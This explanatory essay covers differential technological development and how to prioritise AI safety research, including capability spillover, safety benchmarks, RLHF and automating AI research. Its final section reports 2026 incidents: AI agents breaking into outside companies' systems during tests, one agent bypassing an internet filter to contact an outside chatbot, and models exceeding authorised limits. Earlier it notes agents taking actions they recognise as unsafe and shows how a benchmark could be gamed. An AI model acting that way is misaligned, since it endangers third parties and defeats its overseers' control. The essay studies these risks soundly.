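According to Sandbrink's team, this approach requires people to foresee or identify what a technology will do and to be able to influence when it arrives. The team concludes that both are sometimes possible, even after a harmful technology has spread widely.

Encryption meets both requirements unusually well. Mathematicians already know that a powerful enough quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption in use today, though nobody has built one. They can also design encryption that such a computer couldn't break, and Sandberg describes America's National Security Agency, Google and others racing to put it in place first. The switch needs to happen well before the computer exists, because spies can store encrypted messages now and read them once it does.

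Foresight has often been much worse than this. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger follows from the technology's basic nature. Long before anyone built a nuclear bomb, physicists could expect it to be more destructive than chemical explosives, because they knew that nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly enough for people to watch what happens.

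Changing the dates takes money and patience. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme probably brought the atomic bomb and the moon landing forward by a decade or more, but each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget during an arms race. Solar power is a more useful precedent. The price of solar modules has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total number shipped, so after n doublings the price is

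P(n) = P(0) × 0.8^n

After ten doublings, the price falls to about 11% of where it started. Anyone who buys panels early, when they are a poor bargain, helps make them cheap for later buyers. Not every technology gets cheaper like this, and a funder can't know beforehand that a new vaccine method will.

### If everything possible gets invented

Bostrom's *technology completion conjecture*, which Sandberg quotes from a 2009 paper, gives a reason to think that all this effort is futile. It holds that unless science and technology effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. For example, Leonardo da Vinci drew a flying machine with an airscrew, and a few centuries later there were helicopters. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical computer in the 1820s, and by 1991 engineers had built most of it.

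Taken literally, the conjecture is false, because there are more possible machines than anyone will ever have the time or materials to build. The word "important" makes it hard to refute, since a defender could always say that whatever nobody invented wasn't important. Sandberg thinks the real issue is whether an advanced civilisation could obtain any significant capability that it, or some small group within it, badly wanted. If so, some of those capabilities may be able to end the world. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and expensive factories, but nothing guaranteed that. If people could set off a chain reaction with household ingredients, civilisation might not have survived the discovery.

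But the conjecture is about what people will eventually have and doesn't cover the order in which they get it. In the virus example, both the virus and the vaccine exist by 2050 whatever anyone does, but the risk still depends on the years between them. Sandberg suggests that there is no strong reason why vaccination had to come after long sea voyages. If it had come first, medicine would have ended up with the same vaccines, but they might have prevented the epidemics that killed so many people in the Americas after Europeans arrived.

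### The record of bans

The conjecture would matter less if governments could hold dangerous technologies back indefinitely. Sandberg collects several attempts.

In the 1990s the American government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption by controlling exports, because it worried about criminals and national security. The policy largely failed because code is easy to copy and the internet was making trade global. Bans on recreational drugs have failed on a larger scale. Production and use are still widespread after decades of worldwide effort. Scientific research on the drugs fell sharply, while criminals went on inventing new compounds and new ways to make fentanyl. Banning other technologies for safety's sake could have the same effect, because the researchers who could make them less harmful are the people most likely to obey.

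An international ban on blinding laser weapons has held better. Governments agreed to it in October 1995, before anyone had used such weapons on a battlefield, and it took effect in 1998. Most countries have supported the ban, though some have developed lasers that dazzle people or blind equipment, which may partly get around it. Bans on human reproductive cloning, which most countries brought in after the birth of Dolly the sheep, have also held. Sandberg says this is because hardly anybody wants to clone a person.

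He concludes that a ban can work if the technology needs large, expensive, visible equipment or its use is obvious, if few people want it, and if there is a single point of decision and enforcement. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in small places, when they have strong reasons to want it, and when many parties are involved. None of the bans he looked at was watertight. He picked only a handful of cases, and they can't show how much the bans themselves achieved. Blinding lasers and clones, for example, might be rare even without a treaty if few people want them.

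In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) argues that Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. He compares an imperfect ban to the locks on his house, which won't stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. He suggests that public opposition has kept some kinds of nuclear technology from being developed by making them too expensive, without a law against them. His example of a single point of enforcement is the Dutch company ASML, which has something close to a monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. In 2018 the United States pressed it to restrict sales to China. People in the industry told Nielsen that ASML's lead is enormous and surprisingly hard to copy, and he thinks a competitor might need well over a decade to catch up. For differential development, a ban that delays a technology by ten years may be enough,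 provided someone uses that time to build a defence.

Speeding up a useful technology has an advantage over banning a harmful one, because it needs only one sensible backer, whereas a ban works only if everyone holds back. Suppose ten well-meaning laboratories could each release a modified organism that would do more harm than good, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the *unilateralist's curse*. Now suppose ten funders independently consider a useful vaccine project, and each has a 70% chance of wrongly turning it down. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.7^10, or about 3%.

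### The same device in two classes

A harmful project that looks defensive also needs only one backer, and Nielsen argues that people are much worse at telling defensive technologies from offensive ones than they realise. When he discusses examples with well-informed people, they often deny that there is any ambiguity but reach opposite conclusions. Some say a device connecting the brain to a computer is obviously defensive because it would help people keep up with advanced AI, while others say it is obviously offensive because governments or companies could use it to control people. More information is unlikely to settle this, since both groups already know a good deal.

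The missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed in the 1980s, nicknamed "Star Wars", is a clear example of a defensive technology that could increase the risk of war. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and one of them builds a shield that can stop 90. If its rival attacks first, 910 missiles get through and the shield has made little difference. If the country with the shield attacks first and destroys 900 of its rival's missiles on the ground, the rival can fire back only 100, and 10 get through. With these numbers, the shield mostly helps a country that plans to attack first. The rival knows this, so in a crisis it may decide to fire before its missiles are destroyed. Many analysts made a similar case against Reagan's plan. A shield that could stop all 1,000 missiles, however, would protect its owner whoever attacked first.

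*Geoengineering* means deliberately altering the climate, for instance by putting particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Its supporters see it as a defence against global warming. In 2019, Bostrom advised against developing any form of it that would let individuals make drastic changes to the climate on their own. Alan Robock, an expert on such particles, has warned that using them could disrupt the Indian monsoon and threaten the food supply of a large part of the world's population. The same technology could therefore reduce the risk from heat while increasing the risk of famine in India. Whether it reduces risk overall depends on how bad the warming would have been, and experts disagree about that too.

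Bostrom's own list from 2002 may be the best evidence for the objection. *Existential Risks* names superintelligence as a technology especially worth promoting. It admits that superintelligence has dangers of its own, but says that people will have to face those at some point anyway. A superintelligence that came early could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive nanomachines and adequate defences against them. Nielsen replies that it would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He doubts that many people today would call work on superintelligence a way of reducing risk, and wonders whether opinion has simply followed the news. Around 2002 there was a lot of public worry about nanotechnology and less about AI, and now it is the other way round. (He also finds it plausible that superintelligence may turn out to be essential for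 defence, which he calls unsettling.)

Surveillance was on the 2002 list too, because it makes regulations easier to enforce. Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default, since so many people see it as a tool of tyranny. Both views have merit, because cameras that catch someone building a biological weapon can also help a dictator stay in power permanently.

Calculation doesn't reliably settle such cases. *differential technological development some early thinking* describes a simple model, based on survey answers, in which faster AI could easily reduce the total risk of the most extreme catastrophes. But the model could give the opposite answer with different values for a few quantities that are very hard to estimate.

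Nielsen accepts that there are clear cases, such as safer aircraft and building materials that resist fire. One might doubt even the second example, since asbestos is such a material. These are also existing technologies, whose effects people can see. The principle is supposed to guide decisions about the long-run effects of new technologies, where the classification is least reliable. Funders are already spending money based on that classification.

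### How much of the principle survives

One reply is to classify uses instead of devices. The same interceptor missile can protect cities or missile silos. Protecting cities makes retaliation easier to bear, which may tempt the missile's owner to strike first. If it protects silos, the owner can still hit back after a surprise attack, so a rival has less to gain from launching one. Bostrom's warning about geoengineering was already of this kind, because he objected to forms that one person could use alone, not to every scheme. But owners can change the use later. An interceptor that guards a silo this year may guard a city next year, so the judge also has to ask how easy it would be to switch. *Beyond Defensive Technology*, an online essay, looks for technologies that work only while someone is using them for defence. Such technologies would remove the problem, but most devices aren't like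 that.

Nielsen himself recommends reassessing each technology regularly. The history of refrigeration shows why. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which is poisonous, and manufacturers replaced it with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were much safer to have in a kitchen. At the time, CFCs were a textbook substitute technology, and choosing them was not foolish. They later turned out to be destroying the ozone layer, and manufacturers had to replace them too. Reassessment helps only if people can still act on the result, so it would be useless against a self-replicating machine that had already escaped.

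He also calls for independent assessments from people with different backgrounds, and wonders whether prediction markets could help. They could for ordinary hazards, but *Existential Risks* points out that it would be foolish to bet on human extinction, because the winner could never collect. Independent assessors may disagree, as Nielsen's acquaintances do, but a funder would then learn that the label "defensive" is disputed before spending the money.

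These replies support the principle only for a limited range of technologies. Sandberg says it works best when a technology acts directly on the problem and people can check the result by uncontroversial criteria, as they can when testing whether a vaccine protects people from a virus. He expects it to work badly for general-purpose technologies with long chains of effects. Superintelligence and surveillance are both technologies of this kind. Nielsen's examples therefore don't seem to justify rejecting the whole principle, but it seems just as wrong to use it to decide whether people should have superintelligence sooner, as Bostrom did in 2002.

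### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the idea a more political form in his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism* and called it *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc. Like other enthusiasts for technology, he wants it to advance quickly, but he wants people to focus on technologies that make defence easier than attack. His examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software and tools that help people check what they read.

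Buterin also prefers defences that individuals and small groups can use without trusting a central authority, and says that the "d" can also stand for "decentralised" or "democratic". His reason is that a world government could prevent many disasters by watching everyone, but people would then depend on it staying benign. Surveillance, which passed Bostrom's test in 2002, would usually fail Buterin's, while an air filter passes both.

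In a follow-up in January 2025, Buterin considered what to do if dangerous AI arrives before the defences are ready. He suggested making people legally liable for harm and, if that isn't enough, having a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two. The second proposal would slow development severely, which suggests that even the best-known advocate of accelerating defence doesn't think acceleration is always sufficient.

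*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defence, because defences would have to be adequate in every field where someone could cause a catastrophe. If there were five such fields and a 90% chance of an adequate defence in each, the chance of having all five would be 0.9^5, or about 59%. The report is also pessimistic about using threats of retaliation to fill the gaps, but it accepts that defensive technologies could remove some of the risks. Defending four of the five fields would be better than defending none, unless an attacker could do just as much harm through the fifth.

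*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) is more hopeful. In its model, large organisations defend themselves with the latest science, and small groups attack with science that is T years old. If science grows at a yearly rate g, the ratio of defensive to offensive capabilities is

(s/o) × (1 + g)^T

where s and o are the rates at which science produces each kind. With s equal to o and a lag of 20 years, the ratio is about 1.5 when science grows by 2% a year and 2.2 when it grows by 4%. Faster science widens the defenders' lead. But suppose AI gives small groups immediate access to half of what they used to wait for. The ratios then fall to about 1.2 and 1.4. The defenders are still ahead, by much less. Counting capabilities also flatters them, since an attacker may need only one that nobody can stop.

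Other critics ask who is protected. *Thinking Out Loud*, a set of forum notes on the Sandbrink paper, observes that a large car protects the people inside it but endangers those in smaller cars, and that flood barriers can increase erosion on neighbouring land. A country with good defences may also take more risks with everyone else's safety. Nielsen has a deeper worry, that all these plans assume more technology will fix the problems technology causes. The plans shift power towards the people who build technology, and those who already have little say over it may not see that as protection.

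If money for defence is limited, it should probably go where nobody would otherwise pay. Few companies, for example, will spend much on a vaccine for a virus that doesn't exist yet. But when the first commercial jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, had three crashes in its first year, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft because passengers could see the danger and refuse to fly. Nielsen argues that markets supply safety well in such cases, and badly when the harm is slow, hard to measure or spread across many people.

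### How to classify a technology

A judge can put these points into a short procedure:

1. Name one risk, and the technology or natural hazard that causes it.
2. Say who would use the new technology, for what, and how easily they could change that use.
3. Decide whether it modifies the source of the risk, protects people from it, replaces it or adds to it.
4. Work out how rivals, criminals and the people it protects would respond to it.
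5. Check whether anyone can change when it arrives, and whether they can do so before the risk does.
6. Ask people who disagree with each other to classify it independently, and set a date to look again.

Some companies make DNA to order, and a customer with bad intentions could order parts of a dangerous virus. Many suppliers therefore check orders against lists of known pathogens. This screening is a safety technology because it changes the service that creates the risk. It does little harm to honest customers. A grant can speed it up, and Sandberg wants research on better methods, since checking against a list of known pathogens won't catch a new one.

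The classification could still go wrong, and there are signs to look for:

- Assessors agree on the facts but put the technology in opposite classes.
- People install the safeguard but don't use it, as may have happened with the codes on nuclear weapons.
- The harm moves to somebody else, or people take bigger risks because they feel protected.
- Attackers find more uses for the technology than defenders do.
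- The verdict changes when the news changes, though nobody has learned anything about the technology.

The most likely problem with DNA screening is that customers will find a way around it. Benchtop machines that make DNA are improving, and someone who owns one doesn't have to order from a company. If those machines spread without screening of their own, the companies' checks will protect people less and less, even if they still work as designed.

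## Choose which AI research directions to speed up or slow down

AI research is harder to sort into risk-increasing, safety, defensive and substitute technologies than DNA screening is. For example, a method that makes a language model follow instructions more faithfully makes it less likely to do something its user didn't want, but also makes it more useful, including to people who want to build a more powerful model. *Capability spillover* is the amount by which research meant to make AI safer also makes AI more capable in general. A funder deciding whether to speed up such research needs to know how large the spillover is and how much of it would have happened anyway.

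### Five questions about one direction

The earlier tests reduce to five questions that a funder or laboratory can ask about a single line of research:

1. What outcome should it improve? "Better alignment" is too vague to check. "Fewer cases in which an AI agent enters a computer it was told to leave alone" is something people can count.
2. How large is its capability spillover?
3. How soon would others do the work anyway? This applies to the safety gain as well as to the spillover.
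4. Can people undo it? A company can withdraw a model from its own website, but it can't recall a published method or a set of parameters that thousands of people have downloaded.
5. What evidence would reverse the verdict? The judge should write this down before the results arrive, because almost any result can look encouraging afterwards.

### Two directions that save the same six months

In this invented example, a laboratory can fund only one of two research directions. Direction A would bring forward the safety methods needed for a dangerous kind of AI by 6 months, and the AI itself by 1 month. Direction B would also bring the safety methods forward by 6 months, but the AI by 8 months.

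What matters for this risk is safety's lead, meaning how long before the dangerous AI the safety methods are ready. Each project changes the lead by

months of safety gained − months of capability gained

which is 6 − 1 = +5 for A and 6 − 8 = −2 for B. On these figures B leaves people worse protected than if the laboratory had done nothing.

But the 8-month estimate assumes that nobody else would find the same capability gains. Suppose the gains come from a cheaper training method that several companies have nearly finished developing. If the first of these companies would announce it half a month after B's team, B's team brings capability forward by only half a month. In general, the speed-up is 8 months or the time by which the first rival would trail B's team, whichever is shorter.

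| Rivals would match B's capability gain after | Capability brought forward by | Change in safety's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 0.5 months | +5.5 months |
| 2 months | 2 months | +4 months |
| 8 months or more | 8 months | −2 months |

If nobody else is working on A, its result stays at +5, so B scores higher than A in the first row and lower in the other two. If another group were only 2 months behind A in publishing the same safety method, A's result would fall to 2 − 1 = +1, and B could exceed it more easily.

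The laboratory can't know the rivals' delay. Let p be the chance that it is half a month, and suppose that otherwise nobody would ever find the gains. B then brings capability forward by 0.5p + 8(1 − p) months on average, which is less than A's one month only if p is above about 0.93. So the argument that someone else would have done it anyway justifies choosing B only if the team is very sure that it's true, and the team has an obvious motive to believe it.

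The same argument can also remove B's benefit. If the cheaper training method itself makes the models safer, the rivals will also get the safety gain half a month later, so B's team has achieved 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. B wins only if the rivals would gain the extra capability without doing the safety work.

### Measuring the spillover

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, proposed that safety researchers measure how much each method they test improves both safety and general capability. Safety might be measured by how well a model detects unusual inputs, and general capability by how accurately it recognises ordinary images. A method that improves safety and leaves capability unchanged has clearly helped. If it improves both, the effect is mixed, because a more capable model avoids some accidents but can do more damage if misused.

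They suggest that researchers try to improve the ratio of safety to capabilities. This ratio can't be calculated literally, because a method that doesn't improve capabilities would make it infinite, and the safety and capabilities tests have different units. One way around this is to convert points on a capabilities test into months of progress. If the best models gain 12 points a year on a general test, a method that adds one point represents about a month of progress. The safety measure needs its own conversion, which is harder if nobody knows what score would be safe enough.

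Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study the problems those models will have. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that plenty of safety problems can be studied now, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to build more capable models, since many people are already working on that. Their answer applies the third question again, this time as a reason for restraint.

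Two years later, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to safety benchmarks. If a larger model scores better on a safety benchmark merely because it is larger, a company can present an ordinary gain in capability as progress in safety, a practice the paper calls *safetywashing*.

To test for it, they needed one number for general capability. They took 26 chat models and 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put the scores in a table with one row per model. They rescaled every column to have the same average and spread, then used *principal component analysis* to find the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. A model's capability score is the sum of its rescaled scores, each multiplied by its column's weight. With only two benchmarks, each would get a weight of about 0.71,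 so a model one standard deviation above average on both would score about 1.4. The single score accounted for 71% of the variation among the chat models.

The next step was to rank the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and to compare the rankings with *Spearman's correlation*:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100%, and reversed rankings give −100%. Ren and colleagues rescored every benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model.

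| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Calibration error | Its confidence matches its accuracy | 20.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts designed to get round its refusals | −31.4% |
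| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. Arguments about what a benchmark should measure were poor predictors of the results.

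A small change in scoring can move a benchmark from one group to the other. The *Brier score*, a common measure of whether a model's confidence is justified, is the sum of two parts. If a model gives every answer a confidence of c and is right a fraction a of the time, the score is

(a − c)² + a(1 − a)

where lower is better. The first part measures calibration and the second falls as an accurate model becomes more accurate. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is always certain but right only 90% of the time scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. The overconfident model gets the better score because it knows more. Among chat models the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, while that of the first part alone (strictly, its square root) was 20.1%.

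### What a correlation leaves out

Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good. A coin toss, for example, has no correlation with capability. A high correlation suggests that the property being measured will probably improve as models grow, so safety researchers may do more good by working on something else, even if the property matters.

A larger problem is that these figures don't directly answer the second of the five questions. A correlation across 26 models describes a benchmark, but a funder wants to know what a research project would cause. The companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on teaching them to refuse harmful requests, which would produce a correlation even if neither kind of work helped the other. The test that Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed is better because it compares the same model with and without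 the new method. Even that test misses effects outside the laboratory, such as investors putting more money into the field because the method made a product popular.

Later studies have found a less consistent pattern. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. A knowledge score built from two standard exams had a correlation of +0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, +0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks, and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When newer models were added, the last two correlations became +0.34 and −0.16, but the margins of error are wide enough that neither may really have changed.

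They also show how easily a small sample can mislead. Among the first seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless behaviour seemed worse at resisting harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. Across all 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

In their results, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, ranked first of the 18 models on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, and last at recognising harmless behaviour. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it is incompetent. This matters for spillover because research that made such a model more competent might appear to make it less safe, even if its willingness to do harm hadn't changed.

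*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that someone may reasonably judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-5 can help design a weapon and GPT-2 can't. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), which reviews 40 benchmarks, reports preliminary signs that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. It also finds that agents often recognise an action as unsafe and take it anyway, and that adding safety instructions to the prompt cuts unsafe behaviour by only 5–10%.

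The evidence on training is more encouraging. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes capability and safety as only partly correlated, and reports that training aimed at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability much more than general improvement would predict. A low-spillover research direction should produce this kind of result. Funders should therefore ask applicants for before-and-after tests of both capability and safety, and distrust any single score.

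### Training on human preferences

Developers used to struggle to make language models answer questions helpfully, because a model trained only to predict text may continue a question with more questions. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) largely fixed this. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and developers then train the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017, defended that work in 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

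He expected RLHF to fail in important ways, for example by rewarding models for whatever looks good to a rater. He wanted to make it practical so that researchers would be able and motivated to work on fixes. He does not count every advance in RLHF as an advance in safety.

Hendrycks and Mazeika had already warned that training a model on users' preferences can amount to making it cleverer, because users prefer cleverer models. Christiano thought such training had little commercial effect, because training a model to imitate good answers written by people worked nearly as well. He also argued that safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so their accidental contribution to capability is probably small.

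ChatGPT had come out a few weeks before Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. A critic in the comments replied that RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved a great deal. He thought the public had underestimated language models and would have realized this soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 appeared.

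Their disagreement shrank once they put numbers on it. The critic estimated total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano accepted that, and guessed that without the release of ChatGPT, AI with general human abilities would have arrived 1 to 4 weeks later. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because the new money was aimed more directly at general AI and because ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. The midpoints of their ranges differ by a factor of about five. Both ranges are for ChatGPT as a whole, and the critic attributed at least half of its effect to RLHF, or at least 4 to 8 weeks.

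They disagreed more deeply on the third question. One commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that Christiano's work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters even if others would have done it eventually, and that a harmful effect still has to be weighed against the good ones. He was confident that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good. The commenter thought Schulman was a poor example because he too cared about safety and might have stopped if persuaded that RLHF was speeding up commercial AI, and considered teams with no connection to safety researchers better evidence.

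Nobody ran the experiment that could have settled how much RLHF mattered. OpenAI had released one model trained on highly rated answers and then a similar one trained with RLHF. Christiano thought the difference between them was modest, but commenters pointed out that their original training data might also differ. The critic later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened users in early 2023, but the claim that it was trained without RLHF rests on an outsider's guess.

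Christiano found more compelling the objection that researchers could have waited and spent those years on something that worked at a smaller scale. He had expected the follow-up research, in which AI systems debate each other or break a hard question into easier ones, to start working with fairly small models, but it needed models about 100 times larger than he expected. In the invented example's terms, the spillover came in 2022, before much of the safety gain.

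RLHF is now standard practice and nobody can withdraw it, so a funder today has to judge the next project and doesn't have to decide whether the 2017 work was progress. Making preference training cheaper or more accurate looks like Direction B with rivals close behind, because every large developer already funds that work. Work on RLHF's known failures, such as sycophancy, looks better. In tests by Ren and colleagues, sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, which suggests that ordinary progress won't fix it. The judgment in favor of this work should change if new models become less sycophantic without anyone working on the problem.

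### Interpretability

*Interpretability* researchers try to work out what is going on inside a model from its internal numbers. The outcome to name is something like "auditors detect a hidden aim before the company releases the model". Ren and colleagues left this field out because it had no well-established benchmarks, so they report no correlation for it.

Interpretability research helps make AI more capable through its ideas, since looking inside a finished model doesn't improve that model. In 2022, for example, the designers of H3, an architecture meant to rival the standard one for language models, tested it partly on a pattern-copying task that Anthropic's interpretability researchers had studied. Such borrowing surely has a less direct effect than RLHF has on a product, and it is hard to say how many months it saves. Engineers looking for better architectures would also have found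 other tasks to test them on.

Whether the work can be undone depends on how people use it. One commenter on the RLHF essay imagines rewarding a model whenever a probe of its internal activity indicates that it is being truthful. Training will raise the model's score on the probe, but the probe may then no longer show whether the model is truthful. It remains useful if researchers use it only for checking. A laboratory could therefore support the research but forbid its use as a training signal.

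A good test of whether to stop funding interpretability research would be to plant flaws in some models and give half of the auditors interpretability tools. If those auditors find no more flaws than the others over several rounds, the research is producing knowledge without improving the outcome. The money should then go elsewhere, even if the spillover into AI capabilities is close to zero.

### Scientist AI as a substitute

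The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a replacement for AI agents in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their *Scientist AI* would have no goals of its own and take no actions. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and estimate how likely each answer is. It could help people do research, or serve as a safeguard that estimates the chance of harm before an agent acts.

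To substitute for AI agents, non-agentic AI has to give similar benefits with less risk. Similar benefits are plausible for questions such as which of a thousand molecules to test, but less plausible for tasks that require action, such as booking travel or repairing software, which companies already sell agents to do.

The spillover could be large. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that an agent with a better model of the world is more capable in general, and a Scientist AI would be a good model of the world. Someone could turn it into an agent by asking which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer, reporting the result and asking again. Bengio's team wants safeguards against this, but anyone who obtained a copy of the AI might be able to remove them.

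The proposal does better on the third question. Companies are improving their models' knowledge of the world regardless, but few have a commercial reason to build a system that won't act. So more of the capability gain than of the safety gain would probably happen without Bengio, and in that case Direction B is the better choice. The proposal seems worth funding on a small scale with the parameters kept private, since that decision can be reversed, unlike publication. If outside testers could turn an early version into a competitive agent within a few weeks, the laboratory should stop treating the system as a substitute.

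### Automating AI research

Using AI to do AI research is the direction with the highest stakes. It could supply millions of safety researchers, or it could speed up capabilities so much that their work always comes too late.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) distinguishes a developer's *capability frontier* (how capable its AI already is) from its *safety range* (how capable its AI could be while remaining safe). The developer is safe only while the safety range is above the capability frontier. Doubling the speed of development halves the time researchers have to use each generation of models for safety work before the next one replaces it.

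Suppose a dangerous system and the safety methods for it are both 12 months away. If automation triples the speed of both capability and safety research, the system and the safety methods still arrive together, but governments and users have 4 months to prepare instead of 12. If it triples the speed of capability research but only doubles that of safety research, the system arrives after 4 months and the safety methods after 6.

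*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) explains why the second case may be more likely. Automated researchers make the fastest progress where they can check their own results, and safety is harder to measure than capability. The problems with safety benchmarks are direct evidence of this difficulty. An automated researcher told to raise a model's score on R-Judge, one of the four benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined, could have the model label every record of an agent's behaviour unsafe. The model would score 0.69 without judging any of the records, and five of the 21 models tested scored lower than that.

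Measurements from 2026 show that the automation of AI research has begun, but they differ on how far it has gone. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Claude models did the rating, which is a reason for caution. In July, Kirgis and colleagues' *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* tested agents on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. If that is typical, automation speeds up work that mainly needs engineering before it speeds up work that needs judgement. This would favour capability research over safety research if safety research needs more judgement, and the case that it does is fairly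 strong.

Feedback could make the difference between the two speeds matter more. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that better chips, more spending and better algorithms multiply the *effective compute* available to AI by 1.5, 2.5 and 3 a year. Together that is about 11, which they round down to 10. If AI systems improve the algorithms, and the better algorithms make the systems better at research, the growth rate itself could rise. A simple version of such growth is

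x(t) = x₀ / (1 − kx₀t)

where x is capability, x₀ is its starting value and k sets the strength of the feedback. With x₀ = 1 and k = 0.1 a month, capability doubles in the first 5 months, doubles again in the next 2.5, and becomes infinite at month 10. Nothing real does that, and Genewein and colleagues expect shortages of one kind or another to flatten the curve first. Nobody knows when. They call keeping track of the automation of AI research a fairly modest measure that could be unusually valuable.

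A developer can change the default mix of research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) assumes that a leading laboratory uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Moving five percentage points from capability to safety would double the computing power for safety research and cut that for capability research by a tenth. If the five points came from customers instead, capability research would stay on schedule and customers would lose a ninth of their computing power. Doubling the computing power for safety research may not double its results, especially if the field is short of good measures and people who can judge its output.

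We should probably speed up only some parts of automated AI research. One is the automated search for flaws in models, because people can check each flaw it finds. Automated design of better training methods should not be sped up, whoever runs it, because its purpose is to make models more capable. A developer could stop speeding up the search for flaws if its automated safety researchers kept producing results that experts rejected. It could start speeding up the design of training methods if safety measures were improving faster than capability for several model generations in a row.

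### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Both companies then stopped some of their work.

OpenAI halted deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.) Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted external hacking evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*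 (2026). Neither company stopped all its research. OpenAI began releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, and Anthropic released new models on 1 and 22 September.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in training bypassed the filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. By the end of the month, according to Reuters, it had also shelved the October release of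 GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

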